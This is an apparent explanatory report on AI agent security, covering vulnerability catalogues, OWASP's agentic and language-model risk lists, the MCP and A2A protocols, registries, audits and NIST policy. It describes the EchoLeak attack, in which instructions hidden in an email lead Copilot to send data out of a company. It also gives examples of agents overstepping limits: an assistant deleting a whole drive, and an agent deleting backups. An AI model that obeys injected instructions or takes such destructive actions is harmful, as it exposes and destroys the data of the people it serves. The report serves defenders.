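The bank could ask Maria to confirm the payee and the amount, which might well have caught the old invoice. However, NIST warns that frequent requests teach people to click "allow" without reading. One way it mentions to reduce prompts is to use "flight plans", which let a user approve a set of actions in advance. A plan to pay the caterer's invoice would still have led to the wrong payment if Maria had not noticed which invoice the assistant meant.

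Booth and colleagues ask how an agent might convey the intent behind its actions. The assistant could sign a statement that it was paying for Friday's catering. The bank could verify the signature, but the statement would still be the assistant's interpretation of what Maria wanted.

Two industry coalitions have asked NIST for records that clearly separate human intent from agent execution, as Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*. For Maria's payment, that could mean storing her original request beside the permission the assistant derived from it. Then, when the museum asked the caterer for its €500 back, it could show where the mistake arose.

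## What the catalogues record: OWASP lists, CVE, CWE and MITRE ATLAS

After overpaying its caterer, the museum might want to know whether other organisations have had the same problem and how they prevented a repeat. Security teams usually look for this in four public catalogues: CVE, CWE, MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's risk lists.

| Catalogue | Who adds an entry | On what evidence | What a defender does with it |
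|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | An organisation that the CVE Program has authorised, often the product's vendor | A specific flaw in a specific product | Checks whether it uses the affected version and installs the fix |
| CWE | MITRE, with proposals from outside | A mistake that recurs across products | Looks for the same mistake in its own software |
| MITRE ATLAS | MITRE, with proposals from companies and researchers | Research, a demonstration or a real attack | Tests whether its defences would stop or detect the technique |
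| OWASP lists | Volunteers from industry, academia and government | Expert judgement and known incidents | Decides which risks to examine first |

### One flaw, from report to severity score

In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's emails and documents. The attack that exploits it became known as EchoLeak. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a variant in which an attacker emails hidden instructions to someone at a company. When the recipient later asks Copilot to summarise the conversation, Copilot follows the instructions and sends earlier messages and attachments out of the company, without the recipient having to click on anything.

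Microsoft can assign CVE numbers to flaws in its own products. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* gives the number for EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, as CVE-2025-32711. Customers normally use a CVE record to find out which update they need, as they could for the flaw in MCP Inspector. But Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so Microsoft could fix EchoLeak there and customers had nothing to install. For them, the record serves mainly as notice that their data had been at risk.

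EchoLeak fits the descriptions of two CWE weakness classes. The general class for injection, CWE-74, covers software that passes on outside input without neutralising the parts that another component might treat as commands. A narrower class, CWE-1427, covers prompts that leave a language model unable to distinguish outside input from the developer's instructions. Developers at other companies cannot patch Copilot, but they can use these descriptions to look for the same weakness in their own assistants.

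Finding this weakness is easier than removing it. A developer can protect a database by sending commands and data separately. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that language models have no equivalent, so each defence only makes a successful attack less likely.

The last step is a severity score. EchoLeak scored 9.3 out of 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), where scores of 9.0 and above count as critical. Version 3.1 of CVSS combines two numbers:

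- Exploitability depends on whether an attacker can work remotely, how difficult the attack is, and whether it requires an account or some action by the victim.
- Impact depends on how far the attack exposes data, alters it or makes a system unavailable.

If the damage reaches beyond the flawed component, the formula is:

score = 1.08 × (exploitability + impact), rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

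An easy remote attack that needs no account and no action by the victim has an exploitability of 3.9. If it exposes a lot of data and allows minor changes to it, the impact is 4.7. The total is 1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7), which rounds up to 9.3, EchoLeak's score.

This base score doesn't depend on who uses the product. One company might let its assistant read a single mailbox, while another lets it read every contract and payroll file. Each company can adjust the score for its own circumstances, but to do so it has to know what its assistant can reach.

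### How ATLAS describes the attacker's steps

MITRE, the US nonprofit that started CVE and CWE, also maintains ATLAS, which arranges attacks by tactic (what the attacker wants to achieve at each stage) and technique (how the attacker achieves it). MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists two additions that seem to fit EchoLeak. One is triggered prompt injection, in which hidden instructions take effect only after a later event, such as a request for a summary. The other is exfiltration via an agent's tools, in which the attacker uses those tools to send data out. In the same update, MITRE renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" as "AI Agent Tool Invocation".

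Some of the agent techniques came from the security company Zenity, which had compiled its own matrix of attacks on agents and worked with MITRE to adapt it. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that a larger project with 16 organisations, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase, helped MITRE develop more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies. MITRE now updates ATLAS every month.

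ATLAS grades attack techniques as feasible, demonstrated or realized, depending on whether they have worked in research, in a realistic exercise or in a real attack. A hospital with a small security team could sensibly set priorities by filtering the matrix to see the realized techniques first, although a technique can move from research to criminal use between two reviews.

MITRE also collects incident reports. It says anyone can submit one through a public site, but only a community of trusted contributors receives the anonymised data. A small company could therefore report an attack without being able to search other reports.

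*MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) shows how analysts can use ATLAS. MITRE studied incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can complete tasks without continuous supervision. The team matched the attackers' behaviour to ATLAS techniques and mapped the order of the steps. It then looked for chokepoints, which are techniques that attackers rely on. For example, if several attacks depended on reading passwords from an agent's configuration file, a defender could disrupt all of them by moving the passwords elsewhere.

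Defenders can also simulate attacks. The project that Cunningham and Dotter describe produced scripts for simulating prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, and MITRE plans to release them publicly. However, a simulation tests a defence only against particular wordings, and an attacker can try others.

### How OWASP compiled its agentic list

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a nonprofit known for its list of the ten main risks to web applications. In December 2025 it released the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. More than 100 researchers, companies and other contributors took part over more than a year, according to OWASP (2025). A review board that included people from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute evaluated the list.

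In the launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario describe the ten risks as the "lived experience" of early users. They name an incident or attack for six of the entries, but give only general descriptions of the other four, which cover identity, communication between agents, cascading failures and human trust. Security researchers looking for flaws found some of the named cases, including EchoLeak. These cases show that an attack is possible but give little idea of how often criminals use it.

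Many contributors also sell security products or agents. Microsoft staff helped review the list, and the company later published *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*, which matches the entries to features of Microsoft products. Customers can use it to find the relevant settings, but a match does not show how well a feature works.

### The ten agentic risks and the protocols' rules

The examples below come from *OWASP top 10 for agentic applications 2026* (Sotiropoulos and Berenstein, 2025). Some describe real attacks and others are hypothetical.

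| Entry | Example | Closest rules in MCP or A2A |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01: Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden text in an email makes an assistant send out confidential messages | MCP servers must sanitise outputs; clients should check results before the model reads them |
| ASI02: Tool Misuse and Exploitation | A request to clean up old items leads an agent to delete valid records | MCP servers must validate inputs; clients should ask the user to confirm sensitive operations |
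| ASI03: Identity and Privilege Abuse | A finance agent makes a transfer because an agent with fewer permissions passed on the request | MCP servers must reject tokens meant for other servers; A2A agents must check authorization for every operation |
| ASI04: Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An MCP server posing as an email service copies every message to an attacker | MCP's guidance requires one-click installers to show the command; A2A clients should verify a card's signature |
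| ASI05: Unexpected Code Execution | An agent opens a web page and runs the attacker's script | MCP servers must validate inputs; MCP only recommends a sandbox for local servers |
| ASI06: Memory and Context Poisoning | A booking agent stores false flight prices and later approves inflated fares | Neither protocol controls what an agent remembers; A2A has no explicit ownership rule for contexts |
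| ASI07: Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An attacker registers a fake agent under a copied description | A2A agents must authenticate requests as their cards require; signing a card is optional |
| ASI08: Cascading Failures | One security agent raises a false alarm and others shut down the network | MCP servers must limit the rate of calls; *A2ABreak* found no A2A safeguard against circular delegation |
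| ASI09: Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A manager approves a fraudulent payment because a finance assistant recommends it | MCP clients should show the user a tool's inputs before calling it |
| ASI10: Rogue Agents | An agent with the goal of cutting storage costs deletes the backups | No direct rule; MCP clients should log tool use |

The protocols' strictest rules cover logins, tokens and inputs, which software can check one message at a time. The protocols do much less to address memory, cascading failures and rogue agents. For example, a false flight price may enter an agent's memory weeks before it causes damage, and the booking request it leads to can still be valid.

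A mandatory rule can also fail to prevent the example listed beside it. In the ASI03 case, the finance agent is a confused deputy with a valid token, so the receiving server would accept its request.

Similarly, showing the manager the inputs to a payment helps only if the manager notices that the account number is wrong. The finance assistant's confident recommendation makes the manager less likely to check carefully.

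The categories overlap. In EchoLeak, a hidden instruction changed the assistant's goal (ASI01), and the assistant then misused the access it already had (ASI02). Sotiropoulos et al. file an attack on Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, under tool misuse, but Cycode describes it as a compromise of a product with more than 950,000 installations, so it could also belong under supply chain. So two companies that sort the same incidents by these categories may get different totals.

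OWASP's general remedy is "least agency". Shah explains in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (2026)* that this means granting an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This goes further than limiting its permissions. For example, the accounting firm could let its bookkeeping agent pay invoices from the museum's account but require Maria's approval for any payment above €500. The agent would have the same permission to pay but less freedom to use it.

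### The unfinished list for MCP

OWASP is also preparing a list specifically for MCP. In November 2026 it was still a beta version in pilot testing, with entries numbered for 2025. OWASP gives these ten risks:

1. Token mismanagement and exposed secrets
2. Permissions that grow over time
3. Tool poisoning
4. Compromised software dependencies
5. Command injection
6. Prompt injection through content the model reads
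7. Weak authentication and authorization
8. Missing logs and monitoring
9. Shadow MCP servers
10. Sharing too much context between tasks, users or agents

Most of these correspond to failures the NSA described in May. Shadow servers are ones that employees set up without their organisation's approval, often for an experiment and sometimes with default passwords. A security team can't protect or update a server it doesn't know about, so the NSA recommends scanning internal networks for them.

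The first and last entries concern material that passes through the model. If a password ends up in a model's memory or a log, an attacker may be able to retrieve it with a prompt injection. When several users share a context, one person's private information can appear in another's answer. MCP's token rules would not prevent this leak, since both users may have logged in correctly.

### How incident data changed the list for language models

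OWASP's older list covers applications built on language models. OWASP (2026) published the latest edition on 3 August. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), this list treats the model as a component of an application, while the agentic list covers models that can use tools, keep memories and cause further events. The museum's assistant fits both descriptions, so its developers would need both lists.

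| 2026 rank | 2025 rank | Risk | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt Injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | The application reveals confidential data |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive Agency | The model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs |
| 4 | 3 | Supply Chain | A model, dataset or software package from elsewhere is unsafe |
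| 5 | 4 | Data and Model Poisoning | Somebody tampers with the data that shapes the model |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded Consumption | Requests use up computing resources or money without a limit |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | A believable but wrong output influences a decision or action |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden Context Exposure | A user extracts instructions or tool descriptions meant to stay hidden |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | The system that retrieves text for the model is insecure |
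| 10 | 5 | Improper Output Handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it |

Earlier editions relied on expert judgement alone. For this one, ReversingLabs reports, the project gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm from AI. Software classifiers found 6,639 with enough detail to sort, which left out about 14%. The project then gave the experts' vote three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one-quarter:

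score = 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incident evidence

Suppose experts give one risk 8 out of 10 and it scores 4 on incident data, for a combined score of 7. A second risk with 7 from the experts and 9 on incident data has a combined score of 7.5 and ranks higher. If the experts had given the second risk only 5, its combined score would be 6 and it would rank lower. Incident data can therefore change the ranking when the expert scores are close, but rarely when they are far apart.

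The project's leaders chose these weights because they did not want one unusual year of incidents to outweigh the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. This precaution is reasonable with a first dataset of this kind, but a widespread misjudgement among experts would take several editions to correct unless OWASP gives the incidents more weight.

Prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten if OWASP had ranked risks by incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP attributes this to developers working so hard to prevent it that fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but the incident count can't confirm it, because the count would also be low if victims failed to notice attacks or kept them private, as a company might after an attack on an internal agent.

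By contrast, experts ranked misinformation near the bottom, although it was near the top in the incident data. Invicti suggests that many teams still picture a person reading a wrong answer in a chat window, although a model's answer may now trigger a tool call or change production code. The choice of sources probably also affects the ranking, because a database of AI harm is likely to contain many wrong answers that no vulnerability database would record.

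### Why Excessive Agency rose to third

OWASP lists three causes of excessive agency, and the accounting firm's bookkeeping agent could have all of them. It would have excessive functionality if it had a tool for closing bank accounts, which its job never requires. It would have excessive permissions if its token covered all forty clients while it worked on a task for one. It would have excessive autonomy if it could make large payments without asking anyone.

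The rise from sixth place to third mainly reflects how companies now use models. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most applications were simple chat programs or single-step tools when OWASP first compiled the list. By 2026, agents with memory, tools and file access had become normal, and an attacker who fools one can do more damage.

Excessive agency is also the risk on which expert opinion and incident data agreed most clearly, according to Zenity's Michael Bargury in the September announcement by OWASP (2026). Invicti also reports that they agree on it, but describes sensitive information disclosure as the only entry on which they agree fully. In either case, excessive agency's position depends less on the choice of weights than prompt injection's does.

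Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, objects that restricting agents will make them less secure because they need enough freedom to find and repair their own weaknesses. He told ReversingLabs that "the cure for excessive agency is more agency". An agent that repairs software does need to be able to change it, but the firm could let a repair agent edit and test a copy of its code without giving it access to a client's bank account. Under OWASP's entry, only access that the agent doesn't need would count as excessive.

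Consistent with this, the new edition's overall advice to developers is to stop trying to build a model "that cannot be fooled" and to design the rest of the system so that nothing important breaks when somebody fools the model.

### When an agent does damage with valid permissions

In December 2025 a developer asked Google's AI coding assistant to clear a project's cache. The assistant instead deleted everything on a drive, including photographs and years of work. According to Adversa AI's *OWASP ASI02*, no attacker was involved, and the assistant used permissions it already had.

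CVE is a poor place to record this accident. A CVE entry describes a weakness that somebody could exploit, and nobody exploited anything here. The assistant was arguably still defective, since it misread a routine request. Google could prevent a repeat of this accident by blocking deletions outside the project's folder. But the assistant might misread a different request, and a vendor can't promise a language model that never misunderstands anyone.

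CWE covers the case somewhat better because it has a class, CWE-250, for software that runs with unnecessary privileges. That class would apply if the assistant had no reason to reach the rest of the drive. ATLAS is of little use here because its techniques describe what an adversary does. Adversa AI files the case under tool misuse on OWASP's agentic list, and excessive agency would also fit.

The museum's overpayment is harder still to classify, because nobody attacked either agent and even the narrow token allowed the payment. Microsoft warns of this kind of failure, in which an agent can be "working as designed" while taking steps a person would probably not approve.

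The closest category is the language-model list's "misinformation", which now covers believable errors that influence an agent's actions. After reading it, the museum might have its assistant look for revised invoices before paying. But a risk list doesn't record individual events, so another museum searching it would not find this overpayment. A database of AI harm could record it, but a €500 mistake is unlikely to reach one unless the museum reports it.

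Official definitions of an incident have a similar gap. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Microsoft, in comments to NIST, both said existing US definitions do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. For example, the definition in FISMA, the law on security in federal agencies, covers events that endanger data or systems "without lawful authority" or that break a law or security policy. An agent that deletes the wrong files with valid permissions may do neither.

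### Proposals for an AI vulnerability database

NIST received more than 80 substantive comments on agent security in March 2026. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network asked for an extension of ATLAS and a vulnerability database for AI, modelled on CVE. Such a database could record model weaknesses that are not specific to one product. If one kind of hidden instruction worked against a model that fifty companies had built into their agents, all fifty could learn of it from a single entry.

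Commenters most often said that NIST should extend existing frameworks rather than create a parallel one. Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi and several trade associations took this position. They were mainly discussing NIST's security guidance, so they did not necessarily oppose a shared database. But their argument also applies to a database, because a second register could give the same flaw two numbers and make security teams search twice.

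CVE can already record many flaws in agents. EchoLeak has a CVE number, and Zhou and colleagues' study of MCP logins led to nine more. A new database would therefore be most useful for weaknesses in models themselves, which are the hardest to describe in CVE's terms. A model may follow a hidden instruction on one attempt and ignore it on the next, so a second researcher might not be able to reproduce the flaw. The provider may also change the model before anyone investigates.

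Deciding when to close an entry would be difficult. A conventional record can direct users to a corrected version. If defences against prompt injection only reduce the chance that an attack succeeds, as Soroko argues, the database's operators would have to decide how low that chance must be for the flaw to count as fixed. An attacker who can try thousands of times might still get through at that rate.

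A database of flaws would not help the museum either, since its problem was a mistaken action by agents with valid permissions. The museum would need a register of incidents that records the task, tools, permissions and damage in each case. Companies may hesitate to publish this information because it can reveal private data or lead to a lawsuit. MITRE's sharing scheme reduces this risk by anonymising reports, but it also restricts who can learn from them.

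Wallsten and Oh Lam are concerned that a voluntary NIST standard for agents can become a practical requirement once courts, insurers and government buyers start to use it. The App Association, which represents small developers, warned that guidance written with the largest companies in mind could shut its members out. A reporting system that required a dedicated security team could also exclude them.

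### Scoring the severity of agent flaws

OWASP has a separate project to score the severity of flaws in AI systems, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Bargury is one of the project's leaders. A table in the 2026 language-model list relates its ten risks to AIVSS and eight other frameworks, including CWE and ATLAS.

The argument for a separate score is that the same flaw can do much more damage in one agent than in another. Suppose two agents use the same software and are equally vulnerable to hidden instructions, but one summarises restaurant reviews and the other pays invoices. A successful attack on the first produces a bad recommendation, while one on the second could empty an account. An agent's tools, memory and freedom to act without approval all affect how serious the flaw is.

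Those same factors make it difficult to assign a single public score. The vendor that assigns a CVE number knows its product, but it may not know which MCP servers a customer has connected or whether that customer requires approval for payments. A customer can also make an existing score obsolete by adding a payment tool. Autonomy has no natural unit, so two assessors could score the same agent differently.

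CVSS already has part of this problem, so it lets companies adjust the base score. A score for agents would depend far more on such adjustments. The accounting firm could work out a score for its bookkeeping agent, but the company that supplied the underlying model could not, because it doesn't know which clients' accounts the agent can reach or which payments need approval.

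## What protocol owners, platforms and certifiers can enforce

A vendor can ship an agent with a weakness even if every vulnerability catalogue describes it. The vendor has more reason to fix the weakness if someone can refuse it a listing, a certificate or a contract.

| Body | What it can check | What it can withhold | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP's maintainers | Whether an official software kit passes the protocol's tests | A high rank | The kit's maintainers |
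| Registry or app directory | Who published a server and how it describes its tools | A listing | Server developers |
| Certifier | Policies, records and test results within an agreed scope | A certificate | The company that ordered the audit |
| Customer | Whatever its contract lets it inspect | Payment or renewal | Its supplier |
| Insurer | What the applicant discloses | Cover | The company it insures |

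None of these bodies can stop a company from running an MCP server at its own web address, because MCP's licence lets anyone use the specification.

### Who governs the protocols

The Agentic AI Foundation hosts MCP and A2A but has little control over their requirements. When MCP joined, Model Context Protocol (2025) explained that the foundation's Governing Board decides on budgets, members and new projects, while each project controls its own technical direction. So the board could not order MCP to make authentication mandatory.

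Membership fees buy influence over the Agentic AI Foundation. According to the foundation's *Members*, a Platinum membership costs $350,000 for a company already in the Linux Foundation and guarantees a board seat, but none of the eight Platinum memberships was available in April 2026. Gold members pay $200,000 and elect someone to a shared seat, while the smallest companies can join for $5,000. Approved universities, nonprofits and government bodies pay nothing but have no vote. Nalley (2026), the board's chair, explains in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* that a Technical Committee with one representative from each Platinum member reviews proposed projects.

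The governance rules of Model Context Protocol (MCP) reserve no seats for companies. Core Maintainers meet every two weeks to vote on proposals, and two Lead Maintainers can veto any decision. Both Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, work at Anthropic, according to McDaniel in *AGNTCon + MCPCon 2026*. They hold their posts as individuals, but for now two Anthropic employees can block any change to a protocol that the company's rivals depend on. A dissatisfied rival could copy the specification and develop its own version, though probably not under the MCP name.

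### Tests before a rule becomes final

A conformance test checks whether an implementation does what the specification says. Under a rule introduced with the July 2026 version, a proposal that changes MCP's observable behaviour cannot become final without one. Model Context Protocol explains that the rule is needed because programmers translate the specification's English into code, and two software development kits that both count as compliant sometimes behave differently.

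1. The proposal's sponsor makes sure that somebody writes a test and that a sample implementation passes it.
2. A file lists every MUST, MUST NOT, SHOULD and SHOULD NOT in the proposal. Beside each is the check that covers it or a reason for leaving it out.
3. The sponsor confirms that the file is complete.

Breaking a MUST counts as a failure, while breaking a SHOULD only produces a warning.

The tests cover only behavior that another program can observe. For example, a test can send a server a request that names one tool in the header and another in the body, then check whether the server rejects it. No such test can check whether a chat program showed its user the inputs to a payment, so the file can list that kind of requirement as an exclusion. Advice on hardening software against attack is also exempt. Proposals that became final before the testing rule took effect don't need tests,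 so some older requirements may have none.

### How MCP ranks its official kits

Most developers build clients and servers with a software development kit (SDK), a library that handles the protocol. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* sorts the official SDKs into three tiers.

| Requirement | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of required tests passed | 100% | 80% | No minimum |
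| Support for new protocol features | Before the new version's release | Within six months | No commitment |
| Fix for a critical bug | Within seven days | Within two weeks | No requirement |

Critical bugs include any security flaw with a CVSS score of 7.0 or more. An SDK's maintainers assess their own SDK and submit the evidence, and a working group decides. The group may demote an SDK whose tests have failed continuously for four weeks. A test score of 100% does not cover the whole protocol, because it excludes experimental features, extensions and any test under formal dispute.

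Demotion is a mild penalty because developers can still build clients with a demoted SDK. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)* reports that an audit in August 2026 placed the official PHP SDK in Tier 3. It passed all 67 server tests but only 10 of 50 client tests, and failed 38 of the 39 scored login tests. The SDK's maintainers publish the failures, so careful developers can find them, but those developers' customers may never look.

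A2A also has an official test kit for SDK developers. A separate open-source tool, *a2a-compliance*, tests agents already in operation. According to its description, A2A's maintainers reported compliance "near zero" among real endpoints, even though many sites advertise support. That figure comes second-hand from the maker of a testing tool, and an agent might fail on a formatting rule but still work well enough with its partners. Still, it suggests that many vendors either don't run the available tests or don't act on the results.

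### Why a pass does not show that a product is secure

Suppose the bank's payment server passes every MCP test. The tests show that it formats its messages correctly and rejects the malformed requests the test authors thought of, but not whether it sends invoice numbers to a database without checking them, because a general test suite can't specify what the bank's invoice numbers should look like.

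A server can also pass the tests without a safeguard that the specification leaves optional, such as a login. Passing every A2A test would not remove the weaknesses that *A2ABreak* found in the protocol's rules.

An SDK's result also does not apply to the products developers build with it. The accounting firm could use a Tier 1 SDK and still give its bookkeeping agent access to all forty clients' accounts.

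Conformance tests catch some security faults. For example, a test can detect a flaw that Zhou and colleagues found on most of the OAuth servers they tested by attempting a login without PKCE, the safeguard against stolen login codes. However, the new rule on tests "does not mandate security-specific coverage" beyond the MUST requirements in each proposal.

### Whether a failing vendor may use the name

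The Linux Foundation can attach conditions to the names it owns. Its *Trademark Usage* policy lets a company call its product "compatible with" a foundation mark if that is accurate. To call it "certified", the company must pass compliance testing and get explicit permission. A separate policy from LF Projects, a related legal entity, covers MCP's name.

MCP's tier rules rank only official SDKs, though anyone may run the tests and publish a score. The rules do not stop a product that fails from using the MCP name. A vendor whose product fails a few tests can probably still say truthfully that it works with MCP, but it is unclear how many failures would make that claim false.

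Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, has a stricter arrangement. The Linux Foundation's *Open Source Communities and Trademarks* (2020) reports that the companies involved met in Berlin in March 2017 to discuss commercial use of the name, then spent months defining what a conformant version had to do. The foundation can enforce that definition because it owns the trademark. A similar programme for MCP would give vendors a commercial reason to pass the tests. The first official MCP certification from the Agentic AI Foundation instead tests people's knowledge of the protocol.

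### Registries and app directories

The official MCP Registry, still in preview, is a public list of servers. OpenAI and Anthropic run directories of servers that users can add to ChatGPT and Claude.

| | MCP Registry | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Must prove control of the name it publishes under | Must verify its identity as a person or business | Must own the service behind its server or have permission to use it |
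| Tool descriptions | Removes marketing spam | Scans them and rejects annotations that do not match the tool | Scans them and rejects hidden instructions |
| Trial of the tools | Removes servers that do not work | Rejects servers that fail their developer's test cases | A person tests every tool, but only for a Verified listing |
| Later changes | No promise of regular review | Holds new or changed tools until they pass automated checks | Promises ongoing reviews |
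| Security flaws | Not a reason for removal | May remove a server over security concerns | Developer must respond promptly or risk removal |

The registry is deliberately permissive, and it can show who published a server but not whether the server is safe. MCP Registry tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation" and leaves closer checks to package registries and to other directories that draw on its list. It does remove malware, but a removed server's entry stays available with the status "deleted", and each directory that copied the entry has to act on that status.

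OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* partly addresses the problem of tools that change after approval. If a developer swaps a harmless description for a harmful one, as in the WhatsApp demonstration, the approved description stays in use until the new one passes automated checks. But a change to the server's code would take effect immediately, because OpenAI stores the tool definitions and not the software behind them.

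A server normally needs only an automatic scan to get a Community listing in Anthropic's directory. Anthropic may then select servers that seem highly useful for Verified review, in which a person tests each tool. Reviewers can therefore focus on the servers that will benefit the most users, but an obscure server with a tool for deleting records may never get a human test. Anthropic was promising "one review process for everyone" as recently as April, so developers cannot count on a directory's rules staying the same.

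Directories can make optional parts of MCP compulsory. Both companies expect annotations that state whether a tool only reads data or can also change it. Missing annotations accounted for 30% of rejections, according to Anthropic's help pages. A missing annotation is easy to detect, but a false one may go unnoticed unless somebody tries the tool. Anthropic's directory policy also requires OAuth for remote servers that need a login, so one that relies on a fixed key could follow the MCP specification and still not qualify for a listing.

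Anthropic's policy also excludes software that transfers money, unless Anthropic gives written permission. The bank's payment tool would normally be ineligible for listing, but the museum could still connect it to Claude as a custom connector. OpenAI also allows custom connections. Losing a listing mainly makes it harder for new users to find a developer's server, which matters a great deal to a start-up but very little to a bank whose customers already have its address.

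OpenAI may remove a listing "at any time and for any reason", though the developer can appeal. This lets the company act quickly against a dangerous server but gives honest developers little certainty.

### What auditors test

AIUC-1 is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's standard for AI agents. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems.

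| | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the certificate | An agent product | An organisation's management of AI |
| What the auditor examines | More than 50 technical and legal safeguards, including the results of tests on the agent | Policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and evidence that staff follow them |
| How often | Yearly, with technical tests at least every three months | Every three years, with yearly checks in between |
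| Who pays | The vendor | The organisation |

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could show the museum that its accounting firm has someone responsible for reviewing AI risks, but not that anybody had tried to trick the bookkeeping agent into paying a false invoice. An AIUC-1 audit comes closer because it includes attacks on the product itself, but the museum would need to check that the tests covered the version and tools its accountant uses.

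An agent's powers can also grow between audits. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes agents in financial services that started out supporting human decisions. Their operators relaxed the confirmation rules step by step, until the agents had far more authority than the original controls assumed. Quarterly tests might catch this, but only if testers use the customer's actual settings rather than just the vendor's standard configuration.

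In both schemes, the company being audited pays the auditor, so the auditor has some reason to keep the client happy. Financial auditing has the same problem. The developer of AIUC-1 also arranges insurance for agents, so it has a commercial reason to want tests that predict losses.

### Contracts and insurance

A customer can ask for safeguards that no general standard covers. In its contract with Northway Freight, the pharmacy chain could require advance notice of any subcontractor and regular tests to check that other customers cannot open its conversations. The contract could also let the chain withhold payment if Northway's agent reports a booking as completed and no lorry comes. These terms would give the chain some of the information that A2A allows Northway's agent to keep private.

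The contract would bind only Northway. If Northway's agent passes paperwork to a customs broker, Northway needs a similar contract with the broker, and the other parties in the chain have to rely on Northway to enforce it.

Small organisations also have little bargaining power. Anthropic's directory terms apply as written, with rare exceptions for strategic partners. A museum that buys a standard agent subscription will probably be offered fixed terms too. It may do better to choose a product that larger customers have already inspected.

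An insurer can make safeguards a condition of cover. It could insure the accounting firm against mistaken payments only if a person approves every transfer above €500, and refuse a claim if the firm had switched that approval off. But insurers base prices on records of past losses, and companies often keep agent failures private. Without those records, an insurer may charge a careful firm and a careless one about the same, or exclude agents from cover.

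### The case for and against voluntary standards

Supporters of voluntary standards argue that they can be developed quickly and that rival companies adopt them. Nalley's main example is MCP Apps, an extension that lets a tool display forms and charts inside a conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together and released it on 26 January 2026, less than seven weeks after the foundation's launch. ChatGPT, Claude and two other products supported it. The seven weeks don't include the work on earlier projects that the two companies built on, but a formal standards body would rarely move so fast.

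Manik Surtani, the foundation's chief technology officer, argues that an open licence lets anyone use a company's code but still leaves the company able to control the trademark and the plans for future versions. McDaniel reports his conclusion from a conference in October: "Neutral governance makes open permanent." The Agentic AI Foundation adds that A2A's partners include direct competitors, who would be unlikely to stay if one of them controlled the protocol. Both arguments explain well why companies adopt a shared protocol, but they don't show that those companies will also adopt its optional safeguards.

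Critics focus on what vendors can leave out. The NSA, for example, criticised MCP for making login optional. Joshi and colleagues argue that even certification standards specify what to control but not how. AIUC-1, for instance, has a control called "prevent unauthorized AI agent actions" but does not prescribe a mechanism. One vendor might meet this control by checking every payment in separate software, while another might rely mostly on instructions that the model can misread. A buyer would have to read the audit report to learn which approach a vendor uses.

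The penalties are also weakest for the vendors that cause the most concern. A company that sells agents to banks has a lot to lose because it needs certificates, insurance and good contracts. The developer of a malicious MCP server needs none of these, and can republish the server under a new name after a directory removes it.

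## What governments require and what they only advise

A government can fine a vendor, even one that ignores directories, certifiers and customers. Most of what governments have published about agents so far is advice. The laws that bind vendors cover products, business conduct or powerful models in general, rather than agents specifically.

### NIST's agent initiative

The main US effort comes from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models and works with industry on standards. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* launched the programme on 17 February 2026 with three lines of work:

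1. NIST supports standards led by industry. It looks for gaps, writes guidelines and takes part in international standards bodies.
2. It supports open protocols by identifying what stops agents from working together. The National Science Foundation funds the security of open-source projects, including agent protocols.
3. It researches agent identity and develops security evaluations that could inform protocol designers and help buyers compare products.

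NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the guidelines as voluntary. According to NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)*, the center makes voluntary agreements with developers. It has no power to order a vendor to follow the guidelines, and its tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", so it is unlikely to issue binding rules.

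The longer name dates from an executive order of 29 September 2026, which told federal departments to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence". Newer documents therefore refer to "SI agents", while earlier ones keep their original wording.

NIST has published several documents on agents since the launch:

| Date in 2026 | Publication | Status |
|---|---|---|
| May | Summary of the consultation on agent security | Report |
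| October | Booth's design principles for agent identity | Blog post |
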